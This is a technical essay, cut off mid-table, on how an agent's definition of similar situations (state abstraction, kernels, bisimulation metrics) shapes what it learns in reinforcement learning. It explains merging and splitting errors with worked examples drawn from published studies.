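# How an agent's notion of "the same situation" shapes what it learns to do

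## How an agent's past experience guides a new choice

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn what to do by trial and error. An agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot, or a language model that types commands into a computer. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that after each action the agent finds out what reward followed and what situation it is now in, but not which action would have been best in the long run.

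An agent has to work out what to do from past experience, but experience does not repeat itself exactly. A delivery robot that reaches a junction at dusk in light rain has almost certainly never been at that junction in the same light, with the same cars parked along the kerb. It can still use what happened at other junctions, provided there is some way to determine which were similar enough to this one. In some systems, a programmer defines similarity by hand, with a table of cases or a measure of distance. In others, it depends on the features a neural network learned in training, a search through stored memories, or the wording of a prompt.

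### The vocabulary, with a delivery robot

Suppose the robot carries parcels across a town. The *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, the address on the parcel, the van about to come round the corner, and whether the street on the left is one-way. The *observation* is the robot's input, here the picture from its front camera. The picture doesn't show the van, and it includes many details that don't affect the delivery, such as the colour of the front doors. Echchahed and Castro (2025) make the same point in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a self-driving car, which may detect the colour of buildings and the kind of trees by the road but needs information about the traffic lights and the positions and speeds of other vehicles.

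At each junction the robot chooses an *action*: left, right or straight on. The world moves to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number its designers assign to what just happened. The reward is −1 for each block driven, 15 for a delivery, and −20 for turning the wrong way into a one-way street, which also ends the run. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the depot to a delivery or an abandoned trip. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from its input.

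The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. A left turn that leads to the customer in five blocks has a return of 15 − 5 = 10. Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and with γ = 0.9 the same five blocks are worth about 5.7, because the delivery comes on the fifth block and counts at only 0.66 of its face value. Kaelbling and colleagues offer several readings of γ: an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an endless sum finite. The number matters in practice. In a small example of theirs with three routes to choose from, the best first move changes when γ falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The robot's trips are short and always end, so the figures below leave the rewards undiscounted.

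The *value* of a state, or of an action taken in a state, is the return the agent can expect from it under the policy it follows afterwards. This is an expectation because the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine an agent that takes action 2 in state 65 twice. The first time it receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15, and the second time it receives 5 and lands in state 44. Even an agent that recognizes its situation perfectly would therefore need to average over such outcomes to estimate the value.

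To estimate a value, the robot can wait until the trip is over and average the returns. Or it can use *bootstrapping*, which means updating one value estimate from the estimate for the next state, without waiting for the full return. The standard rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the state the robot left, s′ the state it reached, r the reward on the way and α a step size. Say the estimate for one junction stands at 6. The robot drives a block, at a cost of 1, and reaches a junction with an estimate of 9. That puts the value of the first junction at 8, and with a step size of one half the estimate moves from 6 to 7. Learning can now go on during the trip, which is a great help in tasks with no clear end. The drawback is that one guess rests on another. If the 9 is too high because the robot has confused that junction with a better one, some of the excess passes to the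 junction before it.

### Similarity as a weight

The robot is now at Park Street, where it has never turned left. It remembers three left turns elsewhere. At Mill Road the return was 10. At Church Lane, where the customer lived seven blocks away, the return was 8. At Station Street the robot drove the wrong way into a one-way street, and the return was −20. Going straight on from Park Street means driving ten blocks to the customer, for a known return of 5.

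A simple way to put these memories to use is a weighted average:

Q(s, a) ≈ (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in the present state s. G₁ to Gₙ are the returns that followed when the agent took the same action before, and each weight w measures how similar the earlier situation was to the present one. The 2023 review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* gives the formula in this form for agents that store and consult past episodes.

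If all three junctions get the same weight, turning left is worth (10 + 8 − 20) / 3, or about −0.7, and the robot goes straight on. If Station Street gets a weight of zero, turning left is worth 9, and the robot turns left. Only the weight of Station Street differs between the two calculations. With full weight for Mill Road and Church Lane, the two options are worth the same when Station Street has a weight of 0.32. At any higher weight, the robot goes straight on.

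If traffic on Park Street may go both ways, 9 is a fair estimate of the value of turning left. If the street is one-way, the true value is −20, and neither average is close. Each return also depends on how the robot drove after the turn, so if the robot has since become better at finding its way, these returns would underestimate the turn's value.

The crudest version of the formula gives past experience a weight of 1 if it comes from the same row of the agent's table as the current situation, and 0 otherwise. A *state abstraction*, a rule that maps many states to one, assigns each situation to a row. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) argue in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that often no two situations are identical, so a rule that merges only identical situations would merge nothing. They instead study rules that merge nearly identical states, and they define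 the reward of a merged state as a weighted average of its members' rewards.

In a plain running average, those inner weights depend on how often the robot visited each member. If one row covers both two-way and one-way junctions, and a third of the remembered left turns led into one-way streets, the row's value for a left turn settles at about −0.7. If only one in ten did, it settles at (9 × 9 − 20) / 10 = 6.1, and the robot turns left at every junction in the row, including those that lead into one-way streets. Two robots whose tables have the same rows can therefore learn opposite policies because they served different neighbourhoods.

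Graded weights avoid the sharp border between rows. They usually come from a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two situations into a weight. *Learning Efficient Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes kernel-based methods that estimate an action's outcome from sampled outcomes of that action, each weighted according to the distance between the states. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, w = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance and the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. Suppose some measure puts Mill Road at distance 0.5 from Park Street, Church Lane at 1 and Station Street at 2.

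| Width σ | Weight of Mill Road | Weight of Church Lane | Weight of Station Street | Estimated value of left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.0003 | 9.6 | left |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 6.8 | left |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 1.9 | straight on |

The same junction is most like Park Street in all three rows. The rows differ in how much experience at less similar junctions counts, and that is enough to change the choice. A nearest-neighbour method, which some language-model agents use to look up past cases, averages only the few most similar cases. With the two nearest junctions and a width of 1, turning left is worth 9.2.

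The sum of the similarity weights also shows how much experience an estimate rests on. At a width of 0.5 the sum is 0.74, or less than one full case, and at a width of 2 it is almost 2.5. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) uses this sum in an algorithm that uses similar cases to estimate where an action will lead. The algorithm adds a constant to the sum to get a generalised count of how much experience bears on an action in a given state.

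A neural network fits the formula only by analogy, because it keeps no list of past returns. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, turn an input into a value estimate, and training changes them slightly after each new result. Since every input passes through the same parameters, a correction for one junction also changes the estimates for others. Suppose a single-layer network estimates the value of turning left by adding up one parameter for each feature in view. Station Street has a hedge and a postbox, while Park Street has only a hedge. The estimate for Station Street is 10, but the return is −20, so the error is −30. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters for the hedge and the postbox each fall by 3. This lowers the estimate for Station Street by 6 and the estimate for Park Street by 3, even though the robot has never turned left at Park Street. The estimate for a junction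 with neither feature doesn't change.

Shared features thus play roughly the same role as the weights in the formula. A deeper network learns its features during training. These internal features, which the network computes from its input, make up its *representation* and determine which inputs it treats as similar. Echchahed and Castro want nearby points in a representation to have similar values, even when the inputs look very different. Training does not guarantee this. The influence of one input on another changes during training, and a correction that raises one estimate may lower another, which cannot happen in an average with positive weights.

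### Merging errors and splitting errors

An agent can misjudge similarity in two ways. It makes a *merging error* when it treats two situations as the same even though they differ in a way that matters for the choice. For example, it might count Station Street as evidence about a two-way Park Street. Treating two situations as different when experience from one would help in the other is a *splitting error*, such as ignoring Mill Road because its front doors are green.

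The definition includes the words "matters for the choice" because a wrong estimate doesn't always change what the agent does. Suppose Park Street is one-way after all and the robot treats all the junctions as the same situation. Its estimate for turning left, −0.7, is far too high, but the robot still correctly goes straight on, which is worth 5. If roadworks then turn the way ahead into a detour of twenty blocks, worth −5, the same estimate leads the robot to turn left into the one-way street.

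More experience does not correct merging errors. If a third of the junctions merged into one row are one-way, the average will still be about −0.7 after a thousand more trips with the same mixture. The agent's own behaviour can make the problem worse. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate can abandon the best action after a run of bad luck and never gather the data that would show its mistake. A merging error can start the same process without any bad luck. A robot that estimates left turns to be worth −0.7 stops making them and never finds out that most are worth about 9. Occasional random choices are a common remedy, but the new returns go into the same mixed average unless the robot also learns to tell the streets apart.

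Drawing every available distinction would leave the robot with no experience of most situations. Ten yes-or-no features (wet road, parked van, school nearby and so on) make 1,024 kinds of junction, and with three actions the robot has 3,072 separate averages to fill. After 600 turns, most of them are empty. Abel and colleagues note the general problem that many learning algorithms need a number of samples that grows polynomially with the number of states, while the number of states grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables that describe the task.

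An agent that averages only a few past cases can choose wrongly even when every case is relevant. Suppose that, because traffic varies, the returns from left turns at two-way junctions follow a bell curve with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 6. Going straight on is worth 5, so the robot chooses wrongly if its average for left turns falls below 5. This happens about once in 260 times when the robot averages sixteen turns, about once in eleven times when it averages four, and about once in four times when it remembers only one.

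This is why removing all of one error tends to increase the other. Finer distinctions remove misleading cases from the average, but they also remove useful ones, leaving fewer cases to learn from. Echchahed and Castro describe the same tension in representations, where too much information slows learning and too little rules out the best policy. More data eases this tension. *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) cites a 2002 theorem by Ormoneit and Sen that the probability of choosing an inferior action goes to zero as the number of samples for every action grows without limit and the kernel narrows at a suitable rate. If the kernel narrows too fast, too few cases remain inside it. The theorem also describes only what happens in the limit, and a robot with three memories is far from that limit.

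The trade-off usually holds, but not always. A robot that stops sorting junctions by door colour and starts sorting them by whether they are one-way has no more categories than before, yet it makes fewer errors of both kinds. An agent's errors therefore depend largely on which differences it counts, as well as on how many.

### When the input hides the difference

So far, the robot's camera pictures have contained enough information to tell the streets apart. But if a tree hides the one-way sign at Station Street, the picture there could be identical to the one at Park Street. This merging error, in which different states give the agent the same input, is called *aliasing*. No kernel or table that works on single pictures can correct it, because the distance between two identical pictures is zero. The robot needs other information, such as a map or a memory of how it got there.

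Echchahed and Castro describe two common ways to give an agent memory. One is to join the last few observations into a single input, as programs that play Atari games often do. The other is to use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step.

*A hippocampo-cerebellar centred network for the learning and execution of sequence-based navigation* describes a maze in which three intersections produce identical sensory input. An agent that relies on the input alone has to treat them alike, even where the route to the goal requires different turns. The researchers defined the agent's state as the current input together with its last three actions, and ran a version without memory as a control. On the correct route, three actions were enough to keep a trace of the first intersection when the agent reached the second, so it could tell the two apart. The extra memory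 also separates situations in which the agent might have used the same experience. With three kinds of input and four possible actions, a history of three actions turns 3 distinguishable situations into as many as 192, though the layout of the maze rules out many of them.

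## Merging states in a small decision problem

The merging errors described so far involved situations that call for different actions, such as junctions with two-way and one-way streets. Merging situations can ruin what the agent learns even when the same action is best in all of them. A problem with only three states can show how.

### Two routes into one row

An agent starts in state S and chooses between two actions. Action a gives a reward of −1 and leads to state A, while action b gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. In either state, the agent then goes right or left, and the episode ends. Going right gives a reward of 10 in A and 0 in B, and going left gives −5 in both.

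The best plan is to take a and then go right, which returns 9. Taking b and then going right returns 0. Since right is the best action in both A and B, a designer who wants a small table might give them a single row, M. This table can still represent the best policy, which is to take a in S and go right in M, but a learner that bootstraps will not find it.

Suppose that a share p of the agent's visits to M are really visits to A. Going right in M then pays 10p on average. This is always better than −5, so M has a value of 10p. A bootstrapping learner values each action in S by its immediate reward plus the value of the row it leads to:

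Q(S, a) = −1 + 10p

Q(S, b) = 0 + 10p

Action b comes out ahead by exactly 1 for every p. The learner takes b, goes right and earns 0 instead of 9.

More experience can change p but not the gap between the two estimates. Say the learner acts at random in S one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. While it prefers b, 5% of its visits to M are to A, and the estimates settle at −0.5 for a and 0.5 for b. If it preferred a at first, 95% of the visits would be to A. The estimates would then move toward 8.5 for a and 9.5 for b, and the learner would switch from a, the better action, to b once they came close to those values.

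When the learner tries a and goes right, the episode earns 9, far more than the estimate of −0.5. A learner that averages full returns from S uses this information. If it acts at random one time in ten in M, its averages are 8.25 for a and −0.25 for b, so it chooses a. A and B still share a row, but the estimates for S no longer depend on that row's value.

Many methods blend the two approaches. If the full return has a weight of λ and the bootstrapped estimate a weight of 1 − λ, the value of action a exceeds that of b by 10λ − 1, so a comes out ahead here whenever λ is above 0.1. However, using the full return means that the learner has to wait for the episode to end, and that each return includes all the chance events along the way.

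Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar comparison on a problem in which two states both look blue to the agent. Going left earns a reward of 3 in one of them but brings a loss in the other. A one-step Q-learner averaged the two and settled, in every run, on a policy worth an expected reward of 1.0. An evolutionary algorithm, which scores whole policies by their total reward and keeps the best, found a policy worth 1.875. That policy enters the good blue state and avoids the bad one, although the agent still can't tell them apart. Such a search has to try many policies, which may be too slow or too dangerous outside a simulation.

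### McCallum's maze

The decision problem with S, A and B has the same structure as a maze that McCallum (1996) used in a proof in *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*. The maze has three T-junctions, x₁, x₂ and x₃. At x₃ the agent faces south and can turn right towards x₁ or left, along a slightly longer corridor, towards x₂. Any turn at x₁ or x₂ eventually brings it back to x₃. The agent's only sensor is a compass that detects whether it is facing north, and it faces north at both x₁ and x₂.

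El Asri and Trischler (2019), in *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, give the rewards as follows.

| Junction | Reward for turning right | Reward for turning left |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | −0.5 (leads to x₁) | −0.7 (leads to x₂) |
| x₁ | 0.7 | −1 |
| x₂ | 1 | −1.3 |

Turning left at x₃ and then right earns 0.3 a round, while turning right both times earns 0.2. The compass is enough to express the better policy, which is to turn right when facing north and left otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9 and all three junctions treated as separate states, turning left at x₃ is worth 1.05 and turning right is worth 0.98. If x₁ and x₂ share a row and count equally in its average, the estimates become 1.19 for left and 1.39 for right, so the agent turns right everywhere.

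McCallum concluded that the distinctions an agent needs to represent the best policy may not be enough to learn it. As with p above, the proportions in the average don't affect the outcome. Turning right is best in the merged row under any mixture, so the choice at x₃ depends only on which corridor has the smaller penalty.

The failure requires two merged states with the same best action but different values, and a larger penalty for reaching the better state. The extra penalty must be smaller than the gain from reaching that state instead of the other. If action a had a penalty of 12 instead of 1, b would be the better choice, and the merge would do no harm. McCallum thought that these conditions could easily occur in practice, which seems right, since reaching a better state often involves a larger penalty.

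McCallum's remedy was to merge states only if they share both their best action and their value. An agent that doesn't know the values can test for this by recording separately what follows each way of entering a row. In the three-state problem, going right in M yields 10 if the agent arrived by a and 0 if it arrived by b, so the agent should split the row. Fluctuating rewards alone are a poor reason to split a row, because they may be due to chance. McCallum's first algorithm of this kind solved small mazes, but it had difficulty finding distinctions that require memory of several steps.

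An office robot looking for a printer can face a more serious kind of aliasing. Suppose two places both look like "hall" to the robot, but the printer is east of one and west of the other. Here the table cannot even express the best policy. If the robot always goes the same way in "hall", it may never arrive, so its expected number of steps is infinite. Choosing at random gets it there eventually, and in one standard version of the problem the best probabilities are about 0.6 for east and 0.4 for west. Full returns can help the robot find good probabilities, but it needs memory or a better sensor to choose correctly each time. A time limit the agent can't observe may hide a difference between states in the same way.

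Another early approach was to avoid aliased states. McCallum describes an algorithm by Whitehead that gives any state with inconsistent rewards such a low value that the agent never returns to it. This works only if the world has no chance events and some route to the goal avoids all such states. In the three-state problem, no such route exists because both actions lead to M.

### A network that merges states by itself

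In these examples, a designer or a poor sensor merged the states. El Asri and Trischler found that a neural network can also learn to merge them. They trained small recurrent networks on McCallum's maze and gave them a different input for each junction, so the input always identified the junction. The training method, REINFORCE, makes actions more or less likely depending on the return that followed. They trained two common designs 50 times each, and 14 runs failed with the LSTM and 10 with the GRU. Every failed run ended in the policy of turning right everywhere. In a failed run that they plotted, the network's internal states for x₁ and x₂ quickly became almost identical.

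The researchers then changed the rewards at x₁ so that the two junctions required different turns. The LSTM no longer failed, and the GRU failed 4 times. In a harder version, where each action was a sequence of two symbols, the network failed in 46 of 50 runs when the junctions had the same best actions and in 5 when they didn't. According to El Asri and Trischler, a network trained only to output the right action can treat two states alike if they share that action, but one trained to output action values cannot, because the values differ. Networks trained on values still failed in a few runs, which the researchers attribute to too little exploration.

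The merge is probably not the whole explanation, since REINFORCE uses full returns, which should let the agent escape the failure. Early in training, a network that still turns at random at the second junction gets an average return of −0.65 after going right at x₃ and −0.85 after going left. If it behaves the same way at x₁ and x₂, going left at x₃ gives the higher average return only once the network turns right there more than five times in six. By then it may hardly ever try left. Rewarding the GRU for varying its choices cut the failures from 10 to 1, which fits this account. But simpler networks without memory had the same early disadvantage and never failed, so the recurrent design must also play a part.

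### Which merges are safe

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the rules for merging states into five types. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of earlier history (the *Markov property*). Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate what each type preserves for planning and for Q-learning. Planning means computing a policy from a known model, and Q-learning is the standard method of learning action values by bootstrapping.

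| What merged states must share | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the same rewards, and the same probabilities of reaching each merged state, for every action | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
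| The best action and its value | Finds an optimal policy | Estimates may never settle unless the agent's behaviour is fixed, but the action with the highest estimate is optimal |
| The best action alone | Can give a worse policy | Can converge to a worse policy |

The model rule is the strictest and amounts to bisimulation, which later researchers turned into a graded distance. States A and B satisfy only the last rule in the table, because going right is best in both but yields 10 in one and 0 in the other.

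Suppose instead that the agent merges A with a state C, where going right also gives a reward of 10 but going left gives −2. The two states share their best action and its value. The estimate for left then lies between −5 and −2 and drifts whenever the agent's behaviour changes the mix of the two states, so it may never settle. This drift does not affect what the agent learns to do, because left never looks better than right and the merged row still passes a value of 10 back to earlier states.

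Looser rules for merging states can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world in which each state also has a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. A rule that merges states only when all their optimal action values match can therefore drop the counter but must keep the colour and position. The colour-changing action is never the best one, so a looser rule that compares only the best action and its value can drop the colour too. With d = 10, the number of states per grid cell falls from 100 to 10 under the stricter rule and to 1 under the looser one. Merging by the best action alone, without its value, keeps just the horizontal position, and planning then produces a worse policy.

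An agent usually has to solve a problem before it knows which states have the same optimal values. Walsh and colleagues suggest first solving a sample of related problems, identifying the features that matter in at least one of them, and ignoring all other features in a new problem. If the sample is small, this method may drop a feature that matters in the new problem.

Merging states because they share a best action can still be useful if the agent does so in only part of its decision-making. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, present a four-state problem where this merging fails in the same way as in the problem with S, A and B. They propose ignoring a feature only inside an *option*, a temporary sub-policy that the agent can start as if it were a single action. Outside the option, the agent keeps a separate value for every state. In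 the three-state problem, an option could treat A and B alike and go right in both, while the estimate for action a would still come from A's own value of 10. If ignoring the feature turns out to be a mistake in some state, the agent can learn not to start the option there.

Jong and Stone's main example is a simulated taxi with 500 states, in which the passenger's destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the car. To detect this, they ran Q-learning 25 times and applied a statistical test to the learned values. A single run would have been misleading. When several actions are equally good, a learner's unfinished estimates rank one above the others by chance, and this can make an irrelevant feature look important.

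### Merging states that are nearly alike

For rules that merge nearly identical states, Abel and colleagues prove a limit on how much value the agent can lose. Suppose the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, planning with the merged states then costs at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

in value, starting from any state.

Averaging over merged states changes each action value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best after the merge can therefore be worse than the true best action by at most twice that amount, since one estimate may be too high and the other too low. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

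With γ = 0.9 the bound is 200ε. But no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in total, so the bound gives no information once ε reaches 0.05, or half a percent of the highest possible value. Abel and colleagues note this limitation. The table shows how quickly the bound becomes uninformative as the agent looks further ahead.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Bound on the loss | ε at which the bound becomes empty | ε needed to guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the highest value |
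|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8ε | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 800ε | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

The rewards for A and B span 15 points, so the difference of 10 becomes an ε of 0.67 after rescaling, which is far outside the useful range. The bound for merging states with similar models is even weaker because it also grows with the number of states. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, it stops being informative at an ε of about 0.00006.

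These are worst-case figures, and merging often does less harm. Abel and colleagues tested five small problems with γ = 0.95. In a ten-state chain, they could merge states without losing any value, and in a grid with mines they lost very little. In a simulated taxi problem, value stayed high until ε reached about 0.025, then fell sharply. They attribute the drop to the all-or-nothing reward, since the taxi earns nothing once merging hides information it needs to finish the trip. A random problem with 100 states had many nearly optimal policies, so its value declined smoothly. In every test they solved the problem first and merged states afterwards, so the results show how much merging the problems allow. An agent that starts with the merged table could do worse.

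### Learning from merged experience

An agent that learns with merged states faces a statistical problem that does not arise in planning. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) demonstrate it in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with four states and a single action. The agent merges states 1 and 2. From either one it moves to B or C, and the probability of moving to B is 0.6 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2.

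Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and records where it goes each time it leaves the merged row. Its first record is B with probability 0.6, and its second is B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the records were independent, both would be B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.36, because a first move to B brings the agent back to state 1, where B is again the more likely result.

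Many proofs of guarantees for agents that learn a model of their environment assume independent samples in order to calculate how many an agent needs before it can trust its estimated probabilities. Starre and colleagues conclude that these proofs do not apply to an agent that learns online and observes only merged states. The algorithms may still work, but their guarantees need a different proof.

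The researchers supply one for R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes the highest reward for any action it has not yet tried often enough. They replace independence with a weaker condition: given everything that happened before, each sample's deviation from its own expected value must average zero. The resulting bound requires about four times as many samples for the same precision. The number of steps the agent needs depends on the number of merged states, which may be far smaller than the original number. But the agent may lose some reward, and the possible loss grows with the differences inside each merged state and roughly with the square of the time horizon. The proof covers only states with similar models, so it does not apply to a merger of A and B.

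Merging can also destroy the Markov property, since the agent's earlier actions may help predict what happens next in a merged state. This happens in row M, where the payoff depends on whether the agent arrived by a or by b. But Majeed and Hutter (2018) show in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* that losing the Markov property does not by itself prevent good behaviour.

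Their example is a grid world that is nearly symmetrical about a diagonal, so an agent can merge each cell with its mirror image. In one cell, moving up originally leads to a neighbouring cell worth 3.74, and moving down leads to one worth 3.01. They swap these destinations and adjust the immediate reward for each action to offset exactly the discounted difference of 0.73. The cell now works differently from its mirror image, so a model of the merged cell would mispredict where the agent goes. But the merge still leads to good choices, because each action is worth as much as before.

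Majeed and Hutter prove guarantees of near-optimal behaviour for merges of this kind, including in environments where the whole history may matter. The problem with merging A and B is therefore more specific than the loss of the Markov property. The merged row passes the same value back to S for two states worth different amounts.

### Merging states to reuse skills

Merging states can also help an agent carry what it has learned from one task to another. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) starts from the observation that opening a door doesn't depend on its colour or on the shape of the key. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the research dates from 2018 to 2021.

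Vereecken and colleagues compare situations by predicted *outcomes*, features of the environment that matter for reward and mean the same thing in every task. Two states count as alike if the agent predicts the same outcomes from both, even if the states belong to different tasks. They prove that this allows optimal transfer between tasks in which a fixed sequence of actions does as well as a policy that reacts to each new state. It helps only where the tasks overlap, because an agent has nothing to reuse in a situation whose predicted outcomes never came up before.

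To get around this limit, they learn short skills from demonstrations and let the agent combine them. Like Jong and Stone's sub-policies, the skills are options, so the agent can reuse part of an old solution without treating the whole new task as familiar. In their experiments, these skills considerably sped up learning in new tasks.

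## Three definitions of similarity in one jumping game

An agent that carries experience from one task to another needs a way to tell which situations in the two tasks correspond. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of doing this on a very simple video game. The comparison is unusually clean because anyone can work out by hand which pictures the agent should treat alike.

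### The game

*Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) introduced the game. A block starts at the left of the screen and has to get past an obstacle to reach the right edge. It has two actions, right and jump. The jump follows a fixed arc that clears the obstacle from only one starting distance, so an agent is unlikely to succeed by luck. The agent's input is the screen image. Moving the obstacle and changing the floor height produces a family of related tasks.

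An agent can solve the training tasks in two ways. It can measure the gap between the block and the obstacle, and jump when the gap is the right size. Or it can recognise each task by the position of its obstacle and memorise where on the screen to jump. Both work in training, but memorised positions are useless once the obstacle moves. Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained an agent on 6 tasks and tested it on 1,265 others. It solved all 6 training tasks but only 36 of the others, or 2.8%. This is a splitting error, because the agent didn't apply what it had learned about a gap in one place when the same gap appeared elsewhere on the screen.

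The researchers then placed the game screen at a random position inside a larger black picture in each episode. Position no longer predicted when to jump, but the gap still did, and the best agent solved 1,263 of the 1,265 test tasks. It could also jump over two obstacles in a row, which it had never seen in training. However, someone had to know that position was irrelevant and build this into the training by hand.

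The researchers tried a less hand-designed method, training the agent's network so that a second network could not identify which task the agent was playing. The training achieved this, but the agent did no better on new tasks. Removing the information that distinguishes tasks does not by itself group together the images that require a jump.

The experiment in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning using Policy Similarity Embeddings* (Agarwal, 2021) combined 26 obstacle positions with 11 floor heights to make 286 layouts, 18 for training and 268 for testing. The agent learned by imitating optimal runs of the training tasks, so it did not have to discover the right moment to jump, only to recognise it in new pictures.

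### Distances built from rewards

Bisimulation, the strictest rule for merging states, demands an exact match. If an action leads to a rewarding state with probability 0.70 from one state and 0.71 from another, the rule keeps the two apart, however small the reward. Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no rule with a distance. In the form that most later work uses, the distance between states s and t is

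d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s and P(s, a) stands for the probabilities of the possible next states. For each action, the formula adds the difference in immediate reward to a discounted distance between the places where the action leads. The action with the largest total sets the distance, which is zero exactly when the two states are bisimilar.

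W is the *Wasserstein distance*, which extends a distance between states to a distance between probability distributions over states. Ferns and colleagues explain it as a shipping problem in which one distribution gives the supply at each state and the other gives the demand. Each shipment adds the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels, and W is the smallest total among plans that meet every demand. Suppose an action leads from s to state u with probability 0.7 and to state v with probability 0.3, while from t it leads to each with probability 0.5. If u and v are 4 apart, the best plan ships 0.2 from u to v, so W is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

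The definition is circular, because the distance between two states depends on the distances between their successors. To compute the distances, a program sets them all to zero and applies the formula repeatedly. After one round the distances reflect immediate rewards, and after two rounds they also reflect the rewards one step later. With γ below 1, they converge to a single answer. This resembles bootstrapping, except that the program updates estimates for pairs of states.

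The distance is useful because it limits how much the values of two states can differ. If d(s, t) is 3, the best achievable returns from s and t differ by at most 3. States with equal values can still be far apart.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes such distances as games between two players. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher replies with an action in the other state and pairs up the possible next states. The challenger collects the difference in reward, and play continues from the new pair. The distance is the total the challenger can collect against the matcher's best replies.

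In the original metric, the matcher has to reply with the same action. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, let the matcher choose any action. In a symmetrical building, going south from a room on the north side can then match going north from its mirror image. Zurek and colleagues use the game to extend these distances to tasks without discounting, where the older recursion can have infinitely many solutions. Their version has a single solution, which can be infinite.

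The original metric can greatly exaggerate differences because the challenger may pick an action that no sensible agent would take. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an example with two states where the agent can earn reward K at every step, by taking action a in one and action b in the other. With γ = 0.9, both states are worth 10K, yet the distance between them is also 10K. Computing the metric also requires a list of all states, which is impractical for large problems.

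Castro proposed a distance that follows a single policy π:

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ W(P(s), P(t))

Here r(s) and P(s) are the expected reward and the next-state probabilities when the agent follows π from s. The definition no longer takes a maximum over actions, so actions that π never takes don't affect the distance. If neither the world nor the policy involves chance, each state has one successor and W is the distance between the two successors. The distance between the original states is then the discounted sum of the reward differences between the two runs. The new metric bounds the difference between the states' values under π, just as the original metric bounds the difference between their best achievable values.

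### A distance built from actions

Agarwal and colleagues changed one term. Their *policy similarity metric* compares the best actions in two states instead of the rewards:

d(x, y) = D(π\*(x), π\*(y)) + γ W(P(x), P(y))

The states x and y may come from different tasks, and π\* is the best policy in each state's own task. D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. When each policy always picks a single action, D can be 0 if the actions match and 1 if they don't. Because the formula also includes the next states, two states are close only if the same actions are best now and for many steps afterwards.

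Three pictures from the game show how the definitions differ. Suppose the block has to jump when it is exactly 14 pixels from the obstacle, and the run ends at pixel 57. The block moves one pixel per step, including in the air. As in the 2021 experiment, the agent earns 1 for each step and 100 for reaching the right edge. The obstacle stands at pixel 34 in the near game and at pixel 44 in the far game. N20 shows the near game with the block at pixel 20, and F20 and F30 show the far game with the block at pixels 20 and 30. The agent should jump in N20 and F30 and go right in F20.

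With γ = 0.99, the distances from N20 are as follows.

| Definition of distance | N20 to F20 (different best action) | N20 to F30 (same best action) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, all actions | 88 | 154 |
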